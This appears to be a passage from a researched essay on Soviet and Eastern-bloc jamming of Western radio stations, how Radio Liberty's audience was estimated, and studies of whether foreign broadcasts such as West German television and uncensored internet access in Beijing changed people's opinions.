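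Moscow also hoped for something in return when it eased jamming. Ilychev noted that the BBC had reduced its broadcasts to the Soviet Union after the blanket jamming stopped, and dropped Soviet languages other than Russian. In October 1963, four months after the Soviets stopped jamming VOA, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin complained to the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson about Radio Liberty and other "subversive" stations, while pointing out that VOA was no longer jammed. In *Memorandum Prepared by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, Thompson wondered whether Moscow wanted an excuse to resume jamming, but doubted it because Dobrynin had taken care to say he was not making a formal complaint.

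The clearest explanation of this selectivity is the memorandum that Ligachev and the KGB head, Chebrikov, sent to the Central Committee on 25 September 1986. The two men sorted the eight foreign stations the Soviet Union was then jamming by how dangerous they thought the programmes were. They considered Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe, Deutsche Welle and Kol Israel (the Voice of Israel) openly anti-Soviet. They thought VOA and the BBC were biased but tried to sound impartial, and that Radio Beijing and Radio Korea were unfriendly but too crude to be very convincing.

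Ligachev and Chebrikov proposed to stop jamming VOA, the BBC, Radio Beijing and Radio Korea, and to use the freed equipment for "higher-quality and reliable jamming" of the other four stations. They couldn't jam every station well, so they preferred to concentrate on the ones they objected to most.

Their ranking of the Western stations fits James Oliver's 1974 scores for tone, but tone can't explain the whole pattern. In 1963 and 1973 the Soviets paused their jamming of Deutsche Welle along with VOA and the BBC, which suggests that tone mattered less at those times than the fact that all three spoke for recognized foreign institutions. Ideology was not decisive either, since Sinchenko's 1982 list of stations jammed in Ukraine included those of Communist Albania and China.

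The Soviet Union largely carried out the plan. It stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, used those transmitters to jam Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty. When it stopped jamming VOA later that year, it moved two more transmitters to jamming Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Continue Jamming 2 Stations*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the VOA decision "an act of good will" and credited glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. Some Soviet leaders may have meant this sincerely, but jamming of Radio Liberty at first increased under glasnost.

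The 1986 reasoning doesn't explain why Moscow stopped jamming Radio Liberty two years later. The Soviet government didn't announce the change or give a reason for it. American officials suggested that Gorbachev wanted to make a gesture before meeting Reagan and George Bush the following week, or to remove an objection to holding a human rights conference in Moscow. Malcolm Forbes Jr., who chaired the board that oversaw the station, said Soviet officials had told him that jamming made them look foolish. All of these explanations are plausible, but the Wilson Center's collection includes no Soviet document on the decision.

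### Receivers, penalties and better programmes

Soviet leaders also tried to limit what radio sets could pick up. On 25 April 1963, two months before the Soviet Union stopped jamming VOA, Khrushchev asked the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, to have officials work on sets that would receive only Soviet stations. Boris Ponomarev objected that amateurs would quickly modify the sets, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of CC CPSU Presidium Meeting on Restricting Soviet Shortwave Receivers* (1963).

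Ponomarev had good grounds for saying so. In 1960 Ilychev had reported that people were altering radios on a massive scale in Georgia, Azerbaijan and several Russian and Ukrainian regions. For 250 rubles, disabled war veterans who understood radio equipment would add a shortwave band that carried only foreign stations. Even in GUM, the big Moscow department store, strangers approached customers buying radios and offered to do the work. Ilychev estimated that the country already had up to 20 million sets that could receive foreign stations, so changing what the factories made would have taken years to have much effect.

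Propaganda against the stations was a more routine measure. Party activists described the broadcasters as paid agents of Western governments. In 1958 a state committee, with help from the KGB, held a press conference in Moscow at which supposed former employees denounced the stations. The bloc's intelligence services also placed agents on the stations' staffs. One of them, Pavel Minařík, worked at Radio Free Europe for Czechoslovak intelligence from 1968 to 1976 and then appeared at a staged press conference in Prague. At a joint meeting that year, the bloc's services discussed holding a public tribunal against the stations, but they never held one.

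The Soviet authorities might put a listener's name on a list, but they prosecuted only people who passed on what they had heard, charging them with spreading false information about Soviet life or with anti-Soviet propaganda. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, told the Hoover conference that the KGB arrested 414 people for "anti-Soviet" activity between 1965 and 1971 and gave official warnings to 44,730. These figures cover every kind of dissent and don't separate out cases involving radio, but they suggest that the KGB relied far more on warnings than on arrests. Poland had been harsher in the early 1950s, when courts often sentenced people caught listening to Radio Free Europe to several months of hard labour, and sometimes to two years.

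Romania's government stopped jamming but still persecuted listeners. Relations between its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Radio Free Europe soured in the late 1970s, and in June 1980 the secret police set up a unit called "Ether" to watch listeners throughout the country. By the end of the 1980s, the unit was investigating people who might only intend to listen. In February 1981, a bomb at the station's Munich headquarters severely injured several employees. The Wilson Center cites Hungarian, Czechoslovak and East German records indicating that Ceaușescu's government had hired the terrorist Carlos the Jackal to attack the station.

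Ilychev himself proposed improving Soviet radio. His 1960 report found that people east of the Volga had almost no national news in the evening. Moscow broadcast its main bulletin at 19:00, when it was 1:00 in the Siberian city of Chita, while VOA broadcast a programme at 22:00 Chita time. In the mornings, VOA broadcast its news half an hour before most of Moscow's bulletins. Soviet stations offered dull talks and "mediocre concerts". In Tajikistan, people were listening to foreign radio in teahouses, mainly because local programmes were poor.

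Ilychev wanted hourly news for the eastern regions, more popular programmes when VOA and the BBC were on air, and a study of whether powerful jammers could carry Soviet broadcasts instead. Radio Mayak, which broadcast light music, commentary and news, was close to what he wanted, but Soviet engineers also used it for jamming. Kissinger reported that in 1969 they were playing Mayak over VOA on some shortwave bands and the usual harsh buzz on others.

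### Soviet broadcasts to the West

The Soviet Union broadcast for many hours but had few listeners in the industrial democracies. Members of Radio Moscow's German service saw a problem as early as 1957, when they wrote to Khrushchev to propose a Warsaw Pact station modelled on Radio Free Europe and formally independent of the government. In the 1963 discussion of receivers, Soviet leaders seemed to believe that the United States had stopped making shortwave sets to keep Americans from hearing Moscow. But Americans had little use for shortwave because they had plenty of local stations.

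Broadcasts from the East could still cause trouble in a country with a strong Communist party. The Italian Communist Party broadcast an Italian-language programme, *Oggi in Italia* ("Today in Italy"), from Prague, and in 1951 it added a late-evening edition on medium wave, which ordinary sets could receive. Radio Atlantico del Sur (2026), a radio blog, reports that Italy's state broadcaster responded on air to the programme's accusations. In December 1954 the Italian government threatened to break off relations with Czechoslovakia, and in 1958 it tried again to stop the broadcasts through diplomatic channels, but failed.

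Western governments mostly did not jam communist broadcasts. Frank Shakespeare, the director of the US Information Agency, pointed out in the early 1970s that the United States did not jam Chinese broadcasts and that Americans could find Chinese views in their own press. Jamming would have kept very little from them, and it would have weakened the West's complaint that Soviet jamming was illegal. Western restraint was consistent with the principle of the free flow of information, but these governments gave up little by it. It is hard to know how firmly they would have held to the principle if millions of their citizens had been listening to Radio Moscow.

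### The Munich transmitter

American restraint had at least one exception. A European conference in Copenhagen in 1948 assigned the long-wave frequency of 173 kilohertz to the Soviet Union. VOA nevertheless used it for a one-megawatt transmitter in Munich, twice as powerful as the Soviet transmitter near Moscow. The Soviets said VOA was jamming them. Barraclough (2024), in *Germany*, quotes an account by W. Edwards in which the United States used the transmitter as a bargaining chip. The transmitter went off the air soon after the Soviets stopped jamming VOA in June 1963, returned when they resumed in August 1968, and shut down again a month after they stopped in September 1973.

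Edwards probably dates the Munich transmitter's return too early. Kissinger's 1969 memorandum lists reactivating it as an option, so it was still silent almost a year after Soviet jamming had resumed. Kissinger called reactivation the "ultimate" response and thought it undesirable. Nixon found the American reaction so far "much too soft" and demanded a strong protest, and Kissinger sent him a follow-up on 12 July. By May 1971 senators were questioning the State Department about the transmitter, so it probably came back on air between those two dates. The record still supports Edwards's broader point that Washington linked the transmitter to Soviet jamming.

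At the 1971 hearing, Assistant Secretary of State Martin Hillenbrand denied that VOA was jamming "in a technical sense", because it was sending an intelligible programme. The State Department also argued that Germany was not a party to the Copenhagen agreement. But Kissinger had told Nixon privately that the transmitter effectively blocked Radio Moscow's broadcasts to Eastern Europe. The Soviets could have made Hillenbrand's argument about their jamming with Mayak, which was also a real programme, though they usually distorted it. An intelligible programme interfered with a listener's reception of another station about as much as noise did.

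### The offer at Reykjavik

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet propaganda chief Alexander Yakovlev told Charles Wick, the director of the US Information Agency, that Moscow would stop jamming Voice of America if the Soviet Union could broadcast to Americans on medium wave, from a transmitter in the United States or offshore. Wick replied, "You've got a deal."

The Heritage Foundation's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* (1986), a hostile account, suggests that Wick had misunderstood Yakovlev's offer. Wick had earlier proposed that each side buy time on the other's AM stations, but Yakovlev was offering only to end jamming. The offer did not cover Radio Liberty or Radio Free Europe. Wick returned home and began asking American broadcasters to make time available. An interagency committee then suggested that he leave jamming to the State Department.

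The Heritage Foundation suspected that Moscow wanted something in return for a step it would soon have to take anyway. The 1986 memorandum supports this suspicion. Ligachev and Chebrikov had recommended ending the jamming of VOA about two weeks before the summit, for reasons unrelated to American airtime. Their proposal may not yet have been policy when Yakovlev met Wick, but the Soviets would have lost little by no longer jamming VOA, since they wanted the transmitters for other targets.

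### Hungary and Radio Free Europe's rules

A broadcaster can also do harm, and the best-known case is Radio Free Europe's coverage of the Hungarian uprising of October and November 1956. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Johnson (2006) examined the station's scripts and files. He discloses that he worked for the station and its successor for nearly half his career, though not in 1956.

Johnson found no broadcast before the uprising that called for revolt. Once the fighting began, commentators praised the insurgents and relayed calls to continue the struggle. Programmes on 30 October gave tactical military advice, including how to make a Molotov cocktail, and on 1 November a commentator urged Hungarians to keep their weapons. On 4 November, as Soviet troops attacked again, an editor reviewed a London newspaper article predicting that pressure on Washington to send military help would become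 inevitable, and added encouraging remarks of his own. Johnson calls this the only clear case of a broadcast suggesting that Western troops might come.

Granville (2005), in *Radio Free Europe in Hungary, 1956*, is more critical. She agrees that the station did not start the revolution but argues that its broadcasts may have helped bring on the Soviet crackdown and increased casualties. She presents this as a hypothesis, which broadcast scripts alone can't confirm. Johnson's account still reflects badly on the station, because listeners under fire could easily have taken the programmes he describes as encouragement to fight on.

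The station's policy handbook of November 1951 had already warned against promising Western intervention, and a special guidance in September 1952 repeated the warning. The failure lay largely in supervision. According to a document summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, CIA staff noted that the New York office of the station's parent committee had not passed some of the agency's guidance on to Munich. In mid-November 1956 the CIA drafted revised guidelines for the committee, and the State Department approved them with comments. By the end of the month a senior State Department official had reviewed a selection of the Hungarian scripts, and the CIA was examining how the station checked its programmes.

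Radio Free Europe became more careful, though it did not adopt central scripting. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1968, its staff studied the mistakes of 1956 to avoid contributing to violence, and they avoided tactical advice and anything that might encourage armed resistance. A Radio Prague retrospective describes Czechoslovakia's own state radio as "freer" that year than Radio Free Europe. Even in 1956, the Hungarian failure was not typical of the whole station, since Polish Communist leaders later credited its Polish service with not making their own crisis worse that autumn.

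### What the files can't settle

Archives are good evidence of what officials wanted and were prepared to trade, but much weaker evidence of how the broadcasts affected listeners. Amir Weiner, who studied KGB and party reports from the western Soviet Union, warned the Hoover conference against reading them as opinion polls. KGB interrogations after Khrushchev's secret speech of 1956 record people's anger at having to learn of it from foreign radio. But because the KGB was looking for troublemakers, its files can't show how common such anger was. Independent research was dangerous, and in Latvia the KGB persecuted students who tried to survey listeners for sociology projects. The historian Jordan Baev thought it unrealistic to discuss the broadcasts' effect in Bulgaria at all, because he knew of no objective data.

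Jamming is better evidence that officials were worried or annoyed by broadcasts than that the broadcasts had influence. In 1986 the Soviet Union was still jamming Radio Beijing and Radio Korea, although Ligachev and Chebrikov thought their programmes were not very convincing. Former broadcasters still often treat jamming as proof of influence, as Lipien does when he calls it a sign of the broadcasts' effectiveness.

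## Listener surveys: how many people heard the jammed stations

Western researchers could not commission surveys inside the Soviet Union until 1990, so the best estimates of the stations' audience come from interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Radio Liberty's research unit collected more than 50,000 of these interviews between 1972 and 1990 and used a computer simulation to extend the results to the whole adult population. The unit estimated that, for most of the 1980s, around 25% of Soviet adults heard at least one Western station in an average week.

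R. Eugene Parta wrote most of the published accounts of this research. He joined the research unit in 1969 and became its director in 1981, so he is judging his own work, and the results mattered to his employer. Parta recalls in *Under the Radar* (2022) that Radio Liberty survived several attacks from officials and members of Congress because the unit could show that the station had a large audience. But independent institutes did the interviewing, and VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle relied on the same data.

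### Interviewing travellers

At the Brussels World's Fair in 1958, Radio Liberty's staff approached more than 300 Soviet visitors and found 65 who listened to the station. These encounters produced anecdotes but no estimate of the total audience. In 1970 the station's audience research unit, later named Soviet Area Audience and Opinion Research (SAAOR), began to use a standard questionnaire. Parta explains in *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007) that many Soviet travellers refused open interviews because they were in supervised groups and wary of foreigners. Interviewers instead worked the questions into a general conversation about the media and filled in the form immediately afterwards. According to Mytton, a former head of audience research at the BBC World Service, the interviewers memorized the questions and met travellers at popular places in Paris and other Western European cities.

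In Vienna, the head of a research company thought of putting the questions on the backs of postcards of local monuments, so that his staff could ask them openly without bringing out a long form. By the mid-1980s travellers were less nervous, and interviewers could use the questionnaire directly. The unit also compared results from different cities and discarded any that were statistically inconsistent. This comparison would have detected a careless team of interviewers, but not a bias that all the travellers shared.

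*Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) describes the travellers as more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than the Soviet population. About a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9% of adults. The unit could correct for these differences, but not for the authorities' screening of travellers for loyalty. Loyal citizens may have listened less than others, or been less willing to admit listening, especially to Radio Liberty. But people willing to chat with a stranger about foreign media were probably more curious about the outside world than most, which would make the estimates too high.

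The unit separately interviewed Jewish emigrants, who ranked the stations in the same order as the travellers but listened to Western radio at twice the rate. The unit sensibly left them out of its estimates of audience size, since leaving the Soviet Union was a political act.

### Projecting the answers onto the population

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, developed the simulation. In its basic form, it divided Soviet adults into 240 groups by age, education, sex, region and urban or rural residence. For each group, the team estimated the number of people and the share who listened, multiplied the two, and added up the results. Both estimates were difficult because the census tables did not break the population down by all these traits at once, and interviewers met very few people from some groups.

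The team filled the gaps with a method now called iterative proportional fitting. An analyst enters a rough guess for each group, and the program scales the guesses up and down until they match the known totals. *Under the Radar* includes a small numerical example, shown here with added labels. Suppose that half the adults in a region are rural and half urban, and that 40% are educated and 60% less educated. If education had nothing to do with where people lived, 20% of adults would be both rural and educated. The analyst thinks this is too high and enters 10%, but leaves the other three groups unchanged, so the table adds up to only 90%.

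| Group | First guess | After matching rural and urban totals | After matching education totals | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, educated | 10% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Rural, less educated | 30% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Urban, educated | 20% | 20% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Urban, less educated | 30% | 30% | 26.7% | 25.9% |

The final estimates match all known totals, but the split between groups still depends on the first guess. If the analyst had entered 20% for educated rural adults, the program would have kept that figure. To estimate listening where interviews were scarce, the team made a similar assumption, that less-educated people listened less than educated people by the same ratio in every region.

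Parta notes in *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (2007) that ordinary confidence intervals did not apply to these estimates. The weakest figures were for groups such as old, less-educated rural women, who were numerous at home but rarely travelled, so one misclassified respondent could noticeably change the result. A change of one or two percentage points in the national figures therefore means little, while a change of six or seven is more likely to be real. From 1986 the unit also tracked a "core audience" of educated urban adults, for whom it had many more interviews. This group made up about a quarter of the adult population and listened at about twice the national rate.

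### Surveys from inside the Soviet bloc

The Institute of Sociology of the Soviet Academy of Sciences secretly studied the same audience, questioning 6,365 people in six large cities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It avoided a national survey partly because one would have attracted attention. It found that 27% listened to Western radio every week and another 35% occasionally. Parta (2007), in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute*, calls the 27% very close to his own unit's estimates of 20% for 1979, 25.7% for 1980 and 24.7% for 1981.

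The Soviet figure covers only cities, while Parta's covers the whole country, so the two match less closely than they seem to. A little over 60% of the population was urban. If rural people were half as likely to listen as city dwellers, 27% in the cities would mean about 22% nationally, or about 17% if hardly anyone in the countryside listened. But some people probably hid their listening from Soviet interviewers, so the true figure may have been higher. Both sets of data still indicate that tens of millions of people listened.

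The Soviet survey and Parta's unit disagree more about casual listeners. In the Soviet survey, 62% of city dwellers listened regularly or occasionally, while Parta's unit estimated that only 34% of all adults heard a Western station during 1980. About 69% of the Soviet sample gave music and entertainment as a reason for listening, compared with about 20% of the travellers Parta's unit interviewed. Parta convincingly explains that his unit met too few ordinary young people, so its interviews reached people who wanted news more readily than people who wanted pop songs.

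By 1990 Soviet institutes could survey radio audiences openly. In *Data Validation* (2007), Parta compares their results with his unit's estimate that 29% of adults had heard Western radio in the past year. One institute found 30% in three big cities and a small town, and another found 33% nationwide. Mytton concluded from such comparisons that the earlier estimates had been "remarkably accurate", though he noted that the surveys covered different populations.

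The figures for Radio Liberty do not match as well. Parta's unit estimated that 19.1% of adults had heard it in the past year, while the Soviet surveys found 13% in the four cities and 14.2% in the Russian republic. The 13% is hard to reconcile with his estimates, which show Radio Liberty's audience as largest in Moscow and Leningrad, two of the cities surveyed. His figures were also higher than those from local surveys in Leningrad (24% against 20%) and the Baltic republics (18.6% against 14%), though the surveys were a year or two apart. Parta suspected that people were reluctant to tell Soviet interviewers they had listened to a station that their government had vilified for decades. He may be right, but Radio Liberty's researchers may also have somewhat overestimated its audience.

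Official pollsters inside the bloc had their own reasons to misreport audience figures. Poland's Center for Public Opinion and Research secretly reported that Radio Free Europe's audience rose from 31% of adults in 1979 to 53% in 1981. Under martial law, the center retroactively lowered its results, apparently to please the party leadership, according to a study presented at the Hoover Institution conference.

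### The audience during and after jamming

VOA had the largest audience for most of the 1980s, with a weekly reach of about 15%, according to *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta 2007). The BBC reached between 5% and 10%, and Deutsche Welle reached about 5% until its audience began to decline in 1986. Radio Liberty's reach rose from about 7% in 1980 to about 10% in 1985 despite constant jamming.

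The combined reach of the Western stations fell most between 1985 and 1986, from 25.6% to 18.9%. Jamming had little to do with this drop, because the Soviet Union was jamming all four of the main stations in both years. Parta attributes it to Soviet media becoming livelier and less censored. He also suggests that Soviet leaders may have felt safe in ending most of the jamming in 1987 because secret polls showed the same decline. This is speculation, and Ligachev and Chebrikov's stated reason in 1986 was that they wanted the equipment for other targets.

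Radio Liberty's audience rose sharply after jamming of the station stopped in November 1988. Its weekly reach grew from about 10% that year to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, and it overtook VOA. Total listening to Western radio increased only slightly, however, because Radio Liberty drew most of its gain from other Western stations. About 16% of its 1989 audience had never listened to the station before.

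During jamming, people often listened to whichever station they could hear. In 1986, 68% of Radio Liberty's weekly listeners in the core audience also heard another Western station that week, but by 1989 only 48% did. Jamming one station therefore moved some of its listeners to others, so the fall in that station's audience overstates how much jamming helped a government keep out foreign news overall.

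The regional pattern is the best evidence that jamming had kept Radio Liberty's audience down. After jamming stopped, the audience grew most in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest and most effective, and much less in Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The Baltic republics also saw a large increase, but nationalist movements were growing there at the same time. Some of the apparent growth may also have come from travellers being more willing to admit that they listened, since this was safer once their government no longer jammed the station. The 1988 figure comes from a period when the Soviets had turned extra transmitters on Radio Liberty, so the comparison is between unusually heavy jamming and none.

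### How often people listened

Weekly reach counts someone who catches one bulletin the same as someone who listens every night. Jamming could therefore greatly reduce what people heard without changing the figure much. Daily reach, the share of adults who listen on an average day, makes it possible to estimate how often they listened:

listening days per listener per week = 7 × daily reach ÷ weekly reach

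Weekly reach was about 25% of adults in both 1980 and 1989, but daily reach rose from about 8% to about 12%. The average listener therefore tuned in on about 3.4 days a week in 1989, about 50% more than the 2.2 days in 1980. These averages are daily reach multiplied by seven, which gives the listening days per week for every 100 adults, divided by weekly reach, which is how many of those adults listened at all that week. For 1980, the calculation is 7 × 8 ÷ 25.

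The Hoover Institution report incorrectly gives an average daily audience of nearly 25 million for all of 1978 to 1990. Parta gives about 25 million only for 1989 and 1990. At 8% of adults, the daily audience in 1980 would have been at most 17 million.

The calculation suggests that jamming reduced how often people listened more than how many listened, but comparing 1980 with 1989 doesn't isolate the effect of jamming. Until 20 August 1980, the Soviets jammed only one of the four main stations, Radio Liberty, although Parta describes that year as one of listening "under jamming". People could hear VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle freely for most of 1980, as they could in 1989, so the end of jamming on those three stations can explain only a small part of the increase. By 1989, Soviet politics had also become far more eventful, and the press was discussing subjects that had been taboo. When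 the unit asked listeners in 1987 about the effect of glasnost, 13% said they were listening to Western radio more because of it and only 3% said less.

Better evidence comes from a 1985 study by Mark Rhodes, one of the unit's analysts, which Parta (2007) cites. About 51% of listeners told interviewers that they tuned in less often than before the wider jamming resumed in August 1980. They also listened for shorter periods. Yet by 1984 weekly reach had returned to its 1980 level. The study relied on people's memories of their habits several years earlier, and it probably missed those who had given up listening. Still, interviewers asked directly about the return of jamming, and the results agree with the calculation. For AI, too, the number of people who sometimes get around a block on a foreign service would show little about how much they use it.

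### Forbidden fruit

Parta's own figures give little reason to think that jamming increased listening overall. If it had, audiences should have grown when jamming resumed in 1980 and shrunk when it ended. Instead, half the listeners in Rhodes's study cut back after 1980, and Radio Liberty's audience grew by about two thirds after 1988. Jamming may still have made the broadcasts more attractive, as Parta suggests, since "forbidden fruit is often sweeter". Parta's *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007) adds that the Soviet press may have aroused curiosity about the stations by constantly attacking them, which is also plausible.

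Radio Liberty's growth in the early 1980s is weak evidence for the claim. The Soviets had jammed the station since 1953, so jamming alone can't explain why its audience began to grow in 1980. It more likely grew because the station's competitors lost their advantage when the Soviets started jamming them too. Deutsche Welle's decline doesn't support the claim well either, because it began in 1986, before the Soviets stopped jamming the station.

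The data better fit a weaker version of the claim, that jamming may well have made some people curious about Radio Liberty, but most of them tuned in only after the jamming stopped. Parta thinks that some of the station's new listeners in 1989 wanted to try it because it had been off limits for 35 years. They listened for shorter periods and were more critical than the regular audience, and many returned to Soviet media as those improved.

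## Causal studies: whether foreign information changes minds

Tens of millions of Soviet citizens listened to Western radio, but the size of the audience doesn't show whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind. People choose what to listen to, and those who already distrusted the Soviet government had more reason to search for a foreign station. If a survey finds that listeners were more critical of the government than other people, it can't show whether the broadcasts made them critical or their criticism led them to the broadcasts. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) raises this objection to Radio Liberty's interviews with Soviet travellers.

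Testimony has a similar weakness. During the attempted coup of August 1991, two Radio Liberty reporters telephoned reports from inside the besieged Russian parliament, and the station broadcast Boris Yeltsin's call for a general strike. A listener may sincerely believe that Radio Liberty helped defeat the coup, but can only guess what they would have done if the station had been off the air. The people most willing to testify are also probably those to whom the stations mattered most.

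Economists and political scientists have tried to get around these problems by finding or creating situations in which something other than people's opinions determined who received the information. Terrain determined this in East Germany, the ionosphere in Russia, and a lottery in Beijing. Researchers have since run randomized experiments with chatbots. Across these studies, they have found that information can change opinions substantially, though not always in the direction the sender wants, and that many people don't look for it even when it is free.

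### Exposure, demand and effect

Exposure means the information reaches a person. Demand means people seek it out when they can get it. The effect is the difference between what people think after receiving it and what they would have thought without it. Jamming or blocking a foreign source reduces exposure, but this changes public opinion only if people wanted the information and would have been affected by it.

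For a population as a whole, the relationship is roughly:

change in average opinion = share of people who receive the information because of the new access × average effect on those people

If a new station attracts 10% of adults, who would otherwise have heard nothing like it, and moves their opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion among all adults moves by half a point. This calculation leaves out people who hear the information second-hand from friends. Researchers can also estimate the effect on the people reached by dividing the change in average opinion by the share of people the new access reached.

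### Radio Liberty and the 1991 election

In a 2016 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*, Garcia-Arenas studied Radio Liberty's effect on the 1991 Russian presidential election, which Yeltsin won. Shortwave reception in a town varies with the ionosphere, which has nothing to do with how residents feel about communism. Garcia-Arenas used NASA's ionosphere measurements to estimate how available the station was in each electoral district, then compared these estimates with the votes.

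He found that Radio Liberty significantly increased support for Yeltsin and reduced support for the Communists. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, though the effect can still be small. The result held up in placebo tests, which check for an effect where there should be none, and survey evidence also supported it.

The design probably doesn't fully isolate Radio Liberty's effect. Shortwave reception depends partly on latitude and on distance from the transmitter, and Russian regions at different latitudes differed in other ways that could have affected their votes. Good conditions for Radio Liberty may also have been good for VOA or the BBC, so some of the effect may have come from Western radio in general. The study also covers the last year of the Soviet Union, after jamming had ended, so it can't show what the station achieved while it was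 jammed.

Research on a domestic channel suggests that broadcasts can change many votes in Russia. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares voting in the 1999 parliamentary election between areas that could receive the only national television channel independent of the government and areas that could not. About three quarters of the population could receive it. The channel reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. A foreign shortwave station would probably have had a smaller effect, because viewers could watch this channel on an ordinary set, in good quality and without searching for it.

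### West German television in East Germany

Kern and Hainmueller reached a nearly opposite conclusion about West German television. Most East Germans could receive it with an ordinary antenna and watched it regularly, but hills and distance from the transmitters blocked the signal in the south-east around Dresden. East Germans rarely moved house because the state controlled jobs and housing was scarce, so few could have moved into or out of the Dresden district because of its television reception.

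The data come from a secret survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research ran in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. Most of the 3,564 respondents were teenagers or young adults. They filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, so they could see that their answers were anonymous. In Dresden, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts. Access to the signal therefore led about 62% of respondents to watch.

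Viewers and non-viewers held almost the same opinions of the regime. But viewers were self-selected, and the few in Dresden, who had gone to some trouble to get a picture, may have been unusually dissatisfied. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared the districts and divided the difference in regime support by the difference in viewing. The table shows both comparisons on a four-point scale of agreement. The second column also adjusts for respondents' age, sex, education, work and family background.

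| Statement | Viewers compared with non-viewers | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview" | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| "I feel closely attached to East Germany" | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | −0.01 | +0.19 |

Judging from the spread of the answers, the estimated effects are between about 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. These effects apply to people whose viewing depended on whether the signal reached them, not to determined viewers who would have found a way to watch anywhere.

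Kern and Hainmueller tested two explanations. The first was that West German television put people off capitalism by showing crime, drugs and unemployment. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but this could have been chance. The second was that it made dull life in East Germany more bearable. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.40 points, and the evidence for this effect was much clearer. Other surveys had also found that East Germans watched television mainly for entertainment and wanted less politics on their own channels.

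Exit visa applications fit this account. Applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so an application is a stronger sign of discontent than a questionnaire answer. Within the Dresden district, counties with no West German television had about 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, after Kern and Hainmueller merged two, and only three had full reception.

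East German authorities changed their minds about West German broadcasts. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of antennas that pointed west. By the late 1980s, the postal department was reporting constant disputes with people who had installed illegal satellite dishes. In the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials argued that residents had become more content since they got West German television and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials wanted to keep the town's dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The Politburo nevertheless lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

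The study's greatest weakness is that its comparison depends almost entirely on one district. Anything else peculiar to Dresden that lowered support for the regime would look like an effect of missing television. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden was similar to the other districts in consumer spending, housing, pollution and 1946 election results. They also found the same pattern in a 1984 survey, and it held when they replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 from Greifswald, a northern town that also mostly lacked the signal. These checks make it less likely that a peculiarity of Dresden explains the result. Older East Germans may still have reacted differently.

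The Wall fell less than a year after the survey, so West German television may have helped the regime in quiet times but hurt it in a crisis. Many writers have thought that West German reports on the first protests encouraged more people to join. Kern later tested and rejected this idea, according to *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage.

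### Why both findings can be right

Radio Liberty was a surrogate station with a clear anti-communist slant, whereas West German television was made for West Germans and combined serious news, some of it about East Germany, with the films, music and serials they liked. Kern and Hainmueller measured the net effect of West German television's news and entertainment, so the news may well have reduced support for the East German regime while the entertainment raised it by more.

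The two studies also measured different things at different times. In 1991, Russians had a real choice between candidates, and a radio station could help people decide how to vote without changing their basic outlook. In the winter of 1988, East Germans had no such choice, and almost nobody expected the regime to fall. A person who felt a little more content with life could still have voted against the Communists if given the chance.

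An experiment during Russia's 2016 parliamentary election suggests that a programme's effect also depends on its audience. Researchers gave people in randomly chosen cities free access to Russia's only independent online television channel. According to the University of Bremen's *new working paper on the effect of independent media in an autocracy*, the channel reduced support for the state among people who got their news mainly from government television, but made opinions more polarized among those who relied on the internet and social media. A national average may conceal such differences.

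A government could therefore misjudge which foreign broadcasts threatened it. The East German leadership spent years trying to keep out a source that probably helped it. Soviet leaders jammed Radio Liberty longer than the other Western stations and may have judged that threat more accurately, but the evidence that the station influenced votes comes only from after the jamming ended.

### Free access in Beijing

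Researchers in the radio and television studies had to infer who had received the information, but Chen and Yang (2019) could observe this directly in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave randomly selected university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship for 18 months, while a control group used the censored internet as usual. They also encouraged some of the students with access to visit Western news sites for four months. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, dates the experiment to 2015–2017 and puts the number of students at 1,400.

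Free access to an uncensored connection did not by itself lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, but encouragement did, and the habit lasted after the encouragement ended. According to Lantern, an online digest of censorship research, students earned $2.50 for each quiz that required them to visit the Chinese edition of the New York Times. After the payments stopped, they still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than students who had received only access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their uncensored connection.

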